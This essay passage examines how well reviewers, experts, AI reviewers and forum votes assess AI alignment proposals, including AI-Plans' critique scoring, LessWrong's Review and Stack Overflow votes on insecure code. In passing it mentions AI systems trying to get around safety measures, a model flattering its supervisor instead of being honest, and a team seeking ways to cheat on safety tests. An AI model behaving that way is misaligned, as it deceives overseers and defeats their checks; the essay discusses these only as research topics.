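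Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for harsh and generous reviewers would have achieved little. Most of the variation came from how individual reviewers read particular applications. A karma system that adjusts for how strict each user generally is would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

### What expertise adds

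An expert may be someone who knows the field, someone who is good at finding errors, or someone whose opinion the community respects. One person can be all three, but a site that gives experts extra votes has to decide which of these qualities to reward.

Field knowledge does not make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists chosen for a particular application disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the American applications with the 81% and 33% agreement rates, expertise made almost no difference to whether pairs of reviewers agreed on funding. The Norwegian funders in the Hesselberg study did not assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received the most difficult applications. The specialists may also have noticed real problems on which informed people differ, in which case their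 disagreement would be useful.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, assigned reviewers at random. At a research university, 142 researchers each scored 15 grant proposals, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field and to highly novel ones. Specialists may see weaknesses that outsiders overlook, or they may hold familiar work to a stricter standard. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because it measured scores, not flaws or later success. The result still matters to a site that ranks proposals, because a proposal reviewed by outsiders has an advantage, unrelated to its quality, over one reviewed by specialists.

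Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, compared NIH committees' decisions with later citations to the research that came out of the applications, including many that the NIH had turned down. Reviewers were better at judging quality in their own area, but also favoured that area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

Favouring one's own area seems to conflict with Boudreau's result, possibly because NIH committee members can argue for their area when money is scarce, whereas Boudreau's reviewers scored proposals alone. Voters on a safety forum might behave like either group. A researcher who works on debate is probably well placed to spot a broken debate proposal, but also stands to gain if people take debate seriously. Excluding this researcher would remove the bias but also lose the knowledge. It would be better to ask for a written critique,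 which others can check, and to give the researcher's vote no special weight. Since an influential idea can be highly cited and still turn out to be wrong, Li's result is weaker evidence about spotting serious flaws than about recognising promising research.

Skill at finding errors needs a separate test, and the natural one is to give reviewers documents with known errors. A degree, a job title or a record of popular posts is at best indirect evidence of this skill. The BMJ's reviewers all had enough standing in medicine for a leading journal to consult them, yet they missed most of the planted errors.

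Karma measures respect from the community, which can mislead voters as well as help them. For example, trusted users of programming forums sometimes post insecure code. Lorig recounts an early experiment in which Peters and Ceci took 12 published psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Of the nine articles that went through review again, the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

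The loss of a famous university's name is one explanation, but the experiment had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original names, and selective journals reject most of what they receive. We also don't know whether the flaws were real. Either the original reviewers missed them or thought them unimportant, or the new reviewers reported false positives.

### Crowds and experts

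Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared crowds with experts on theatre projects from Kickstarter, a site where members of the public fund projects. Arts experts evaluated proposals that the crowd had already funded or passed over. The two groups agreed to a significant degree, and where they differed, the crowd had usually backed a project that the experts would not have. When the researchers looked at how funded projects turned out, they found no difference in quality between those that only the crowd liked and those that both groups liked.

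This is good evidence that a crowd can do as well as experts when its members are also the eventual audience. A play succeeds partly because many people want to see it, whereas a safety proposal's popularity doesn't affect how well it works.

Product ideas are an intermediate case, because experts usually pick the winners before any customer sees them. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* examines 21 contests in which the public submitted 4,191 ideas to large companies. A simple statistical model could discard 44% of the ideas while losing only 14% of those the experts considered good. In another contest, judged by both internal and external experts, the model predicted the internal experts' choices better than the external experts did. These results measure agreement with the internal experts, so we don't know whether the external experts' favourites would have sold better.

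### AI and human reviewers of the same work

AI reviewers can produce much more consistent decisions than people. *APRES* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees of AI models disagreed with each other less than the human committees had. This consistency is useful to anyone who wants a repeatable ranking, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because AI models can share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

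*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to build a benchmark for comparisons with human reviewers. It estimates how often different reviewers would put two papers from the same conference in the same order.

An AI that agrees with human reviewers only as well as they agree with each other is far from the best possible predictor of their shared opinion. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25. An AI that perfectly predicted their shared opinion would correlate with each of them at 0.5, the square root of 0.25, because its scores would contain no noise. Even that AI would reproduce the reviewers' shared mistakes.

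*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan for a more detailed comparison. GPT-5 Pro would rate 59 papers that paid human experts had already evaluated, using criteria such as strength of evidence and rigour, and would identify each paper's main claims and weaknesses. A second round would use papers whose human evaluations were not yet public, so that the model could not have seen them. The paper also summarises a study by Pataranutaporn and others in which four older models rated 1,220 economics papers. The ratings broadly matched the standing of the journals that had published the papers. Journal standing is itself a product of human judgement, so this comparison also measures agreement between models and people. When the researchers changed the authors' names and institutions, the models favoured elite ones.

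The detection rates from the BMJ trial and the 2026 tests of AI reviewers can't show whether people or AI systems catch more flaws, because the papers and errors were different. A direct comparison requires giving people and AI systems the same documents with known errors.

### When experts share a mistake

Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers are bound to make some errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper loses out every time. The same argument applies to approving safety proposals. A second panel can stop a flawed plan that the first one passed, but only if the two panels tend to miss different flaws.

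The statistics in this section can't detect a flaw that every reviewer overlooks. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as the opinion its reviewers share, which is reasonable when nobody can observe the truth. Under that definition, such a flaw does not lower the paper's quality. Recruiting 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75 has the same limitation, since it gives a more precise estimate of that shared opinion.

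That opinion may depend on something as superficial as familiar wording. In the product contests, wording that was unusual for the contest was one of the most useful signs that experts would reject an idea. The unusual ideas may have been worse, but a shared preference for familiar language would produce the same pattern.

This could happen with a safety proposal such as alignment midtraining. If two expert panels had judged the method only from ordinary chat tests, which did not expose the failure that Baines and colleagues found, both would probably have approved it. Someone who tested cases where the charter conflicted with profit would have rejected it and looked like an outlier.

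Reviewers whose scores are outliers tend to move toward the others. At ICLR, about 30% of the papers that authors did not withdraw had one review at least two points below all the others. The low-scoring reviewer raised the score in half of these cases. The conference accepted 53% of those papers, compared with 19% when the reviewer did not raise the score. The authors may often have answered the objection well, but the scores would look the same if the only reviewer who found a real flaw had yielded to the others.

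## The AI-Plans site and its judged critique contests

AI-Plans is a site that tries to rank safety proposals by critique. Kabir Kumar founded it in 2023 because plans for AI alignment were spread over many papers and forums, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what they were or what was wrong with them. The site set out to collect the plans in one place, list the criticisms of each and sort the good ones from the bad. Kumar hoped people would use it to find the most common problems and to push for regulation against the worst plans. An early AI-Plans post also suggested that engineers could use the ranking to choose an employer, since few would want to work for the company at the bottom.

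In AI-Plans' funding proposal, *Ranked, contributable compendium of alignment plans*, Kumar also warns that someone wealthy but incautious could see a promising plan at the top of the ranking and spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligent AI.

### Voting on critiques instead of plans

On AI-Plans, users vote on critiques, and a plan's score is its strength points minus its vulnerability points. Trusted users' votes count more, and new plans start at the top of the list.

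Kumar's reason for this design was that judging a plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways, while judging a criticism might be simpler. AI-Plans (2024) added that writing a critique is easier than developing a plan, and voting on a critique is easier than writing one. A few people could therefore write plans, more could criticise them, and still more could vote. This reasoning is plausible for critiques that readers can easily check, but judging others takes nearly as much understanding as judging the whole plan.

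The first design counted only criticisms and ranked the plans with the fewest criticism points highest, so no plan could rank above one that nobody had criticised. Counting strengths as well fixed this, but it also allowed praise to cancel out a serious flaw.

The early design also included several safeguards. Users could not vote on their own criticisms. Criticising a new plan would earn extra points, which would have drawn critics to unexamined plans. Researchers could link their accounts on sites such as OpenReview and, if a moderator approved, start with a slightly heavier vote. To catch groups who upvote each other, AI-Plans considered measuring how closely pairs of users' votes on each other's work matched and giving less weight to pairs that matched too closely. Kumar thought this could be very complicated to program. Such a rule might also reduce the weight of some correlated errors,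 but it would have trouble distinguishing friends who trade votes from honest experts who admire each other's critiques for good reasons.

Authors can respond to critiques by revising their plans. In the original design, an author selects the criticisms that the new version is meant to solve, and the site copies the rest to it, so authors can't escape old objections just by reposting. But if the selected criticisms no longer count against the new version, an author can remove a damaging one by claiming to have solved it, at least until somebody posts it again.

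### What the score rewards

Suppose plan A has one fatal flaw, and the critique explaining it earns 10 points, while five other critiques describing modest strengths earn 4 points each. For plan B, a critique describing one real strength earns 6 points, and a critique describing one minor flaw earns 2.

| Plan | Strength points | Vulnerability points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fatal flaw | 5 × 4 = 20 | 10 | +10 |
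| B, minor flaw | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| B, three times as many voters | 18 | 6 | +12 |

Plan A ranks above plan B even though plan A has a fatal flaw and its voters know why it cannot work. The critique that describes this flaw is the most popular critique of either plan, but it would need more than 16 points for plan A to rank below plan B.

The last row of the table shows that turnout also distorts the ranking. If three times as many people vote on plan B and their opinions split the same way, its score rises from 4 to 12 and it overtakes A, although neither plan has changed. Because the site adds votes instead of averaging them, more voters move a plan up the list if it gets more praise than criticism, and down if it gets less.

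Attention was probably very uneven across plans. In January 2024 the site had just over 100 plans and 150 critiques, or about 1.5 critiques per plan. If critics had chosen plans at random, about 22 of 100 plans would have had no critique and another 33 only one. A plan needs at least two critiques to have both a strength and a vulnerability to weigh against each other, and more than half the plans would have had fewer. Critics tend to choose well-known plans, which would leave even more plans without a critique. The number of plans is uncertain, because AI-Plans had counted more than 180 safety papers on the site a few months earlier. With 180 plans, the same calculation gives about 78 with no critique.

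Starting new plans at the top helps with this, because readers see them before anyone has voted. But the top plan may then be the one that the fewest people have examined, which could mislead visitors who take its position as a recommendation.

### Early objections

Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, liked the idea but raised several problems with it in the comments on the founding post. One was that good votes require voters with good judgement, so the site would need such people before its ranking could attract them. Karma doesn't solve this, because if the first voters have poor judgement, the site will pass influence to others with poor judgement.

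Ruby's deeper objection was that many plans need far more background than they appear to. Someone had told Ruby that they understood one researcher's plan reasonably well only after many hours of talking to him. Ruby was also unsure that even a 200-page document had fully conveyed the ideas behind another proposal. If so, only people close to the work can criticise it helpfully, and many critiques will miss the point. Ruby suggested that authors list what a reader needs to know first, and expected some of these lists to be long.

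In his reply, Kumar argued that a plan readers can't understand without talking to its author has a vulnerability in communication. A serious plan should make clear what it is, which problems it aims to solve and how. On AI-Plans, a reader could point out the gap and the author could post a clearer version.

This is a fair standard for authors, since unclear plans waste readers' time. But it doesn't help a voter who misunderstands a plan without realising it. It also lets voters mark a plan down for being hard to follow, just as they would for being unworkable, so the ranking partly measures clarity. Kumar's reply did not address how the site would find competent voters.

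Ruby also doubted that "plan" and "criticism" were the right categories. Much research investigates one question that might be useful to some larger plan. If a critic objects that a plan assumes something uncertain, the best response may be to test the assumption instead of revising the plan to avoid it. Baines and colleagues did this when they ran experiments to see whether midtraining survives small mistakes in later training.

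Austin Chen, who distributed grants through the funding site Manifund, at first declined to support AI-Plans because he thought it would never attract enough users, though he later approved a funding request. Kumar told Chen that almost every alignment researcher he had spoken to liked the project, with two exceptions, who objected that alignment is impossible or that nobody can judge a plan without testing it. Kumar called both objections very important, and the second applies to every ranking of untested proposals.

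### The critique contests

AI-Plans held contests called Critique-a-Thons to produce better critiques than casual visitors were likely to write. For the first, in August 2023, it listed five criteria: accuracy, precision, communication, evidence and novelty. Accuracy meant that a critique described the plan correctly. None of the criteria covered how serious the alleged flaw was.

Participants submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, leaving 11 finalists. In *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*, Kumar then publicly asked for more people to assess them. The September contest received over 70 submissions, according to AI-Plans.

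In the September contest, participants picked a few plans, labelled up to five strengths or vulnerabilities in each, cited evidence from the plan and stated their confidence in each label as a percentage. They then worked in pairs, with one person defending a label and the other attacking it. The next day they swapped sides, and later they repeated the exercise with new partners. Arguing both sides is a sensible way to expose a weak critique before anyone votes on it, but the contests did not measure how much it helped.

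In December, AI-Plans also gave prizes of $100, $60 and $40 to the people who added the most critiques to the site, not counting any with a negative vote total. This directly addressed the shortage of critiques, but it rewarded ten small points more than one decisive objection, a bias the site's formula already had. The larger prizes, of up to $400, went to the best final write-ups.

### What the judges' scores show

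AI-Plans published every judge's scores from December 2023, often with reasons. The judges were Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher who shares the founder's surname; Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit at the French organisation EffiSciences; and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. They did not see the contestants' names, so a contestant's fame should have had little effect on the scores.

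Most judges gave each critique separate scores out of 10 for accuracy and communication, but Soares gave a single rating. The table shows the seven critiques with the highest published means, plus one about provably safe AI. Each pair of numbers lists accuracy first, then communication.

| Critique | R. Kumar | Park | Segerie | Anonymous | Soares | Published mean | Mean, each judge counted once |
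|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri on learning from preferences (1st prize) | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5, 9 | 5 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| NicholasKees and Janus on Cyborgism (2nd prize) | – | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | – | 5 | 6.90 | 6.58 |
| Alvin on path-specific objectives, vulnerability | 8.5, 8 | 9, 6 | – | – | 2 | 6.70 | 5.92 |
| Alvin on path-specific objectives, strength | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | – | – | 2 | 6.40 | 5.67 |
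| Momom2 and AIPanic on weak-to-strong generalisation (3rd prize) | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 4, 6 | 2 | 6.29 | 5.75 |
| Venieri on Constitutional AI | – | 6, 5 | 6.5, 7 | – | – | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Sanyer on silly rules, strength | – | 9, 8 | 4, 7 | – | 2 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Alvin on provably safe AI | – | – | 8.5, 8 | – | 0 | 5.50 | 4.13 |

The organisers averaged all the scores, so a judge who gave two counted twice as much as Soares, the harshest judge, who gave only one. Weighting each judge equally lowers the first-prize critique's mean from 7.5 to 7.25 and the third-prize critique's from 6.286 to 5.75.

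Third prize is hard to explain under either method. AI-Plans said the critique by Momom2 and AIPanic had the third-highest mean, but both of Alvin's critiques of path-specific objectives have higher published means. If each judge counts once, one of Alvin's critiques still scores higher, as does Venieri's critique of Constitutional AI.

A larger problem is that different judges read different critiques. The contest had 15 critiques and five judges, and 44 of the 75 possible pairings of judge and critique received a rating. All five judges rated the first-prize critique, but several others had only two judges. Soares's ratings averaged 2.5 and Park's averaged 7.1, so a critique could gain or lose several places in the ranking depending on who read it. Soares did not rate Venieri's critique of Constitutional AI. If he had given it his average rating, its mean, counting each judge once, would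 have fallen from 6.13 to 4.92.

Some of the gaps in the table are justified recusals. Park declined to score the critique of provably safe AI because Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the plan, was his mentor. He also declined to score a critique whose only reference was a paper he had co-written. His recusals left each of these critiques with two judges.

Segerie and Soares are the only judges who rated all three winners, so their scores give the fairest comparison of the winning critiques. Averaging Segerie's two scores for each critique, and then averaging the result with Soares's rating, gives 5.75 for first prize, 5.25 for second and 4.5 for third. The top two prizes look fairly well supported, since those critiques also score highest of the 12 that both judges rated. The third-prize critique ties with one that won nothing.

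Across those 12 critiques, however, the correlation between Segerie's average scores and Soares's ratings is −0.11, so the two agreed on almost nothing about the order. Most of the disagreement comes from the critique of provably safe AI, which Segerie scored highest and Soares rated lowest. Without it, the correlation is 0.40. On the eight critiques that both Park and Soares scored, their scores correlate at 0.60, even though Park's were far higher. A dozen critiques are too few to estimate reliability, but such disagreement is common on expert panels that judge papers and grants.

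### Facts or priorities?

The judges' comments help show what they disagreed about. More checking might settle a disagreement about facts, but it won't help if the judges agree on the facts and differ on what matters.

The clearest factual disagreement concerns the first-prize critique, which discusses a DeepMind method that trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. The anonymous judge found several false or ungrounded claims in the critique, along with a lot of useful information, and gave it 5 for accuracy. Ramana Kumar, Park and Segerie gave it 9, 8.5 and 8. At least some of the claims should be checkable, but the anonymous judge's comment doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether the other three judges missed errors or the anonymous judge was mistaken.

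The critique of weak-to-strong generalisation received accuracy scores of 9, 7 and 4, and Soares gave it an overall score of 2. In this OpenAI research, a weaker model labels training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The critique praised the experiments but called the tests insufficient and the one on chess largely irrelevant. Segerie and the anonymous judge disagreed about how much a known result proves. Segerie agreed with the critique's analysis apart from some details, while the anonymous judge thought it far too pessimistic because the strong model had not simply copied the weak model's errors.

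Soares thought the critique was wrong about chess, but he mainly objected that it was superficial. He wanted to know which of the hard problems the method might help with, and how it related to preventing AI from killing everyone. Another critique of the same paper, by Tetraspace, argued that a model could learn to flatter its supervisor instead of being honest, since the two look identical on any question the supervisor can evaluate. Soares rated it slightly higher, at 3, because it at least tried to address the deeper issues. The other three judges preferred the first critique by a wide margin, and Segerie found Tetraspace's unclear.

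Soares made similar comments throughout the contest. He called most of the critiques shallow or said they barely addressed the problems he cared about, and he plainly alleged a factual mistake only about chess. His low ratings are therefore weak evidence that the critiques were false.

Other judges also let importance affect their accuracy scores. Segerie gave 3 for accuracy to a critique of Constitutional AI, a method in which one AI system helps train another by following written principles. He found the critique clearly written but thought the critics had failed to see that the work was innovative and interesting. He also gave 3 to a critique that praised a paper on how agents learn from "silly" rules. He considered the paper useless and thought the critics had missed the point that mattered.

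The proposal for provably safe AI shows how such differences could distort a ranking. It aims to control advanced AI with mathematical proofs that it is safe. Alvin objected that a proof covers only a simplified description of the world, so a superintelligent system might exploit whatever the description leaves out. Segerie called this a good critique and gave it 8.5 for accuracy. Soares gave it 0 because he thought it was the wrong critique. In his view, the real problem is that no provable statement about a highly capable AI program would convince us that it was safe.

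Soares gave Alvin's critique a zero, but he thought the plan had a more fundamental problem than the one Alvin described. If he voted the same way on the site, he would downvote a vulnerability, which would raise the plan's score. The ranking would move in the right direction only if somebody also posted the objection he considered correct and enough other people upvoted it.

Asking separately whether a critique is true and how much it matters would probably remove some of this confusion. A few contestants estimated importance. Venieri, for instance, gave 90 out of 100 to the worry that the principles in Constitutional AI are too vague. The site's formula, as AI-Plans describes it, does not include these estimates.

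The judges scored only the critiques, not the plans, so the contest does not show that critiques are harder to judge, and Kumar's original comparison could still be right. But even experts who had agreed to read critiques carefully often disagreed about how good they were, so the votes of ordinary users seem unlikely to settle a critique's quality.

### What became of the ranking

AI-Plans later moved away from ranking. In *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, a collection of short posts that runs into 2026, Kumar describes it as an alignment research lab that hosts hackathons and research programmes. At the time of that post, one of its two research teams was comparing methods of training values into models, and the other was looking for ways to cheat on safety tests. It was still trying to build a peer review platform, and Kumar thought its website explained its work badly. In another post, he describes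 a business that makes courses for companies' lawyers on contracts with AI companies and lawsuits against them, with alignment research a much lower priority.

One of Kumar's to-do lists includes reviewing 108 alignment plans and writing up the karma and voting system. Elsewhere he says he has read more than 120 plans, and he thinks the vast majority don't even try to solve the hard part of alignment. If he is right, the site's list of vulnerabilities may be more useful than its ranking of plans, because most of the plans near the top wouldn't work either.

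Nobody seems to have published a check of the ranking against anything else, such as a second vote by different users or experiments on the plans themselves. The contests offered an easy way to start, because AI-Plans could have compared votes on the site with the judges' scores for any critique that received both. But one expert rated a critique 8.5 for accuracy and another rated it 0, so there is no agreed score to compare its votes with.

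## Forum votes compared with later judgement and with known flaws

Nobody seems to have checked the AI-Plans ranking, but two much larger sites have records that allow a similar check. LessWrong users vote each year on posts that are at least a year old, so we can compare these later votes with the original ones. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, researchers have compared votes with security flaws they could identify by reading the code.

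### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum count votes

LessWrong readers can cast a normal vote or a strong one, and the site's *Vote Strength* lists what each is worth. A normal vote adds or subtracts 1 point, or 2 points once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote starts at 1 point and rises to 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. Two users with 25,000 karma can therefore give a post 20 points with strong votes, as many as 20 newcomers can with normal votes.

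The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical alignment research, built by the LessWrong team. It launched with 50 to 100 members, mainly researchers at AI safety organisations, and its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma score, whereas on LessWrong the karma a user earns from popular fiction also gives their votes on technical proposals more weight.

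One of LessWrong's developers defends weighted votes because elsewhere on the internet, newcomers who arrive once something is popular end up deciding its score. *Revisiting the karma system* criticises a similar system on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, and worried that a small group could decide what everyone else sees, especially among comments, where one or two strong votes stand out. This matters for critique because most critiques on these forums are comments.

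Net scores also hide disagreement. An EA Forum user pointed out that a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. If the 30 downvoters all noticed a flaw, readers can't tell from the score.

Both forums have separate votes for appreciating a comment and for agreeing with it, and only the appreciation vote changes the author's karma. The two votes come close to separate ratings of whether a critique is useful and whether it is true. On the EA Forum, however, the two scores are strongly related. Readers may appreciate comments because they agree with them, true comments may earn both kinds of vote, or widely read comments may collect more votes of both kinds. One user noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores in the feature's first year all defended someone against criticism, usually the movement's leaders. These comments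 may have scored highly because they were right or because voters were loyal to the people being defended.

### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong compares its annual Review to peer review, and says its purpose is to see whether posts still provide value once the hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. The Review has three stages:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to go further.
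2. For four weeks, users write reviews. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the remaining posts, and stronger votes cost more.

A vote of strength *s* uses *s*(*s* + 1)/2 points, so a strength of 1 uses 1 point, 4 uses 10 and 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9. Each increase in strength uses more points than the last, which encourages people to save their strongest votes for the posts they care about most. One user objected that only very active readers know enough posts to use all 500 points, which gives them extra influence.

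Karma adds to that influence. In earlier years, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other votes. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* says the organisers now multiply each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote. Most long-term users' votes count eight or nine times, and a few users' votes count as many as 14 times. The organisers consider karma a messy indicator of judgement, so they chose this scale partly to limit the power of users with very high karma.

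The Review of posts from 2024 started in December 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The table compares this Review with the previous one.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Received a review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
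| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| People who cast at least six votes | 161 | 135 |

In the 2024 Review, 228 of the 363 voters (63%) cast five votes or fewer, so most judged only a tiny share of the posts. A post's result depends partly on who happened to read it, as in the AI-Plans contests.

The organisers ask voters how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, so a voter who thinks that a flawed proposal taught the field a lot has good reason to rank it highly. The organisers do ask reviewers to consider soundness, one of five questions listed in *Reviews as how should this be improved to meet the bar*, along with the post's usefulness and how its author could improve it.

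The 2023 results show that a proposal's rank is a poor guide to its flaws. First place went to a proposal for AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are trying to get around the safety measures. An explanation of the alignment plan of the researcher known as Davidad came 24th, a guide to interior decorating 27th, and an update on a mathematical alignment research agenda 47th. The decorating guide's higher rank doesn't mean it has fewer flaws than the research agenda, and we can't infer from the ranks of the two safety plans above it whether they would work.

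### How well early votes predict later ones

After the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, a LessWrong user compared the karma of about 75 posts with their vote totals in the Review. The correlation was 0.355. It rose to 0.425 without one outlier, a post that the user said voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. Both figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first is roughly 0.14 to 0.54.

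Users disagreed about how well karma tracked the later votes among the most popular posts. One thought it tracked them up to about 150 points and then became much less informative, possibly because popular posts attract votes just by being popular. Another thought the relationship held throughout, apart from three posts with extremely high karma. The voting system may be part of the explanation, since until June 2018 everyone had to vote at full strength.

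The two sets of votes look more alike than independent judgements would, partly because many of the same people voted both times. Someone who missed a flaw in 2018 may have missed it again a year later. Popular posts also have more readers, and people mostly vote on what they have read. The Review adds votes up, as AI-Plans does, so a post that 100 voters have read and liked will beat an equally good one that only 20 have read. Herding in the original votes would increase this advantage by bringing a post more readers.

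However, the comparison covers only the posts that reached the final vote, about 75 of the 1,500 or so that the first Review considered. Leaving out the weaker posts lowers the correlation, as in the study of NIH applications that had all won funding. Karma would probably predict the later votes better across all posts on the site.

The EA Forum held a similar vote, called the Decade Review, in which users rated the value of older posts from −9 to +9. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the top 150 posts in the review with the top 371 posts by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings correlated at 0.47, which Young called a passing grade.

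That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because more than half of the 150 posts were not among the top 371 by karma, and Young gave all of them a rank of 1,000. Some may have ranked as high as 372nd and others far below 1,000th. The correlation therefore mostly measures whether posts near the top of the Decade Review were more likely than lower posts to be in the top 371 by karma.

Young's comparison also can't reveal bad posts that karma overrated, which is the error that matters most for safety. Young started from the posts that did well in the later vote, so a post with high karma that later voters rejected would not be in the data. The comparison can only reveal good posts that karma underrated.

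Comparing votes with the judgement of someone outside the original crowd would be more informative. Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared karma with one researcher's estimates of the impact of eight posts that had won a forum prize. The correlation was about 0.43, but with only eight posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

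### Newer data and technical safety posts

Popular posts drop out partly because there are few places. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* (2025) reports that 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma. Only 50 places were available, so at most about 14% of these posts could win, even if early and later voters agreed perfectly. LessWrong runs play-money prediction markets on whether each of these posts will make the top 50, and starts every market at 14%.

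The article's author made play money by betting against obituaries, April Fools' jokes, fundraising appeals, survey results and project announcements. People had upvoted these posts for good reasons, such as sympathy or amusement, but few would call them important contributions a year later. The author also expected a list of 45 project ideas for interpretability (research on how AI models work internally) to miss out, despite thinking it a good post for the right reader. Much of the gap between karma and the Review therefore arises without anyone discovering a mistake.

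An AI safety post's topic may also shift its score by dozens of points between forums. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get* (Kniejski, 2025) covers 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, 134 of them about AI safety. For every 100 points on the EA Forum, safety posts earned about 150 on LessWrong if they covered risks and hypothetical scenarios, about 97 if they were practical (such as job advice), and about 80 if they were factual (such as news). These estimates come from a simple model that a few unusual posts could skew, and they use EA Forum karma as a rough proxy for quality.

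None of these comparisons separates technical safety proposals from everything else, and there are reasons to expect worse results for proposals. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one researcher predicted that participants in an alignment-only Review would not engage well with technical details, partly because the typical commenter doesn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper. According to the thread's opening post, many people in the field wanted more review, but shared standards of quality are hard to create while researchers still disagree about the basics.

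Good technical reviews also take time. One reviewer of a paper on linear probes, which are simple tools for reading information from inside a model, reported spending about eight hours on the review, half of it rereading the paper and recalling earlier work. Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed some Alignment Forum posts in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. If 94 people have to cover several hundred nominated posts, few posts will get this kind of attention.

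### Criticism in the Review

Written reviews sometimes find serious flaws in admired posts. One Alignment Forum reviewer concluded that a post's core thesis was wrong and that many people had drawn confident but mistaken inferences from it. A LessWrong user who had written several popular reviews found that some of the most persuasive evidence behind key ideas was much weaker than it had seemed. A safety ranking needs this kind of criticism, but it came a year or more after publication, when other researchers may already have built on the mistakes.

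The rules can also discourage criticism, because a critical review may help a flawed proposal more than silence would. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, and a hostile review counts. If a critic explains the flaw in a nominated proposal that nobody else has reviewed, the proposal qualifies for a vote it would otherwise have missed. The review also brings the post back to the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote for it.

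A user who noticed this problem suggested letting critics mark their reviews as critical, so that these reviews wouldn't count towards qualification. Critics can already wait for someone else to post a favourable review, but they have to keep checking and may run out of time. The organisers reward critics by displaying any critical review that earns at least 10 karma whenever the site features the post. For example, readers who come across the winning AI control proposal also see a researcher's argument against that line of work. In the 2018 Review, the organisers also offered reviewers $2,000 in prize money, the same amount they offered authors, according to *Please Critique Things for the Review!*.

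Displaying a critique helps readers even if the ranking stays the same, but it is less clear how often reviews change votes. The organiser who announced the 2024 results singled out the reviewer whom voters disagreed with most. He said that at least one of this person's reviews had influenced his own vote, but that not many reviews had. One voter's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that a critique can be public and prominent without much effect on the ranking.

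Failure in the Review is also hard to interpret. Of the 671 nominated posts from 2024, 475 either received no review or did not end with a positive vote total. Some may have had fatal flaws, and others may have lacked a reader willing to write a few sentences of review.

During the 2024 Review, another user proposed an "anti-review" to find widely loved posts that turned out to be false or badly confused. The user argued that the existing Review collects support for good posts when it should be trying to refute popular ones. Someone replied that this information is already available, since anyone can list the posts with high karma and poor Review results.

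That list would be a poor substitute because it would mix refuted arguments with obituaries and jokes, and leave out any false post that people still believe. In an anti-review, people would at least be looking for errors, although they could find only those that someone could recognise by then. The proposer also expected the social dynamics to be even worse than in the ordinary Review. That makes sense in a small field, where researchers would be voting on whose popular work had misled everyone.

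### Votes on insecure code

Later votes are still opinions, but code allows a stricter test, because a specialist can often tell from the code itself whether it is insecure. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, used this to check votes on Stack Overflow. They searched for answers containing Java code that used security tools, and kept snippets that appeared in similar form more than once. They then read 8,690 snippets and labelled each relevant one using a fixed list of rules. Under these rules, code was insecure if, for example, it accepted any website's certificate without checking it, or had a secret key written directly into it.

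The researchers compared 785 secure answers with 644 insecure ones. The insecure answers scored 14 on average, and the secure ones scored 5. The researchers concluded that users can't rely on votes to find secure answers.

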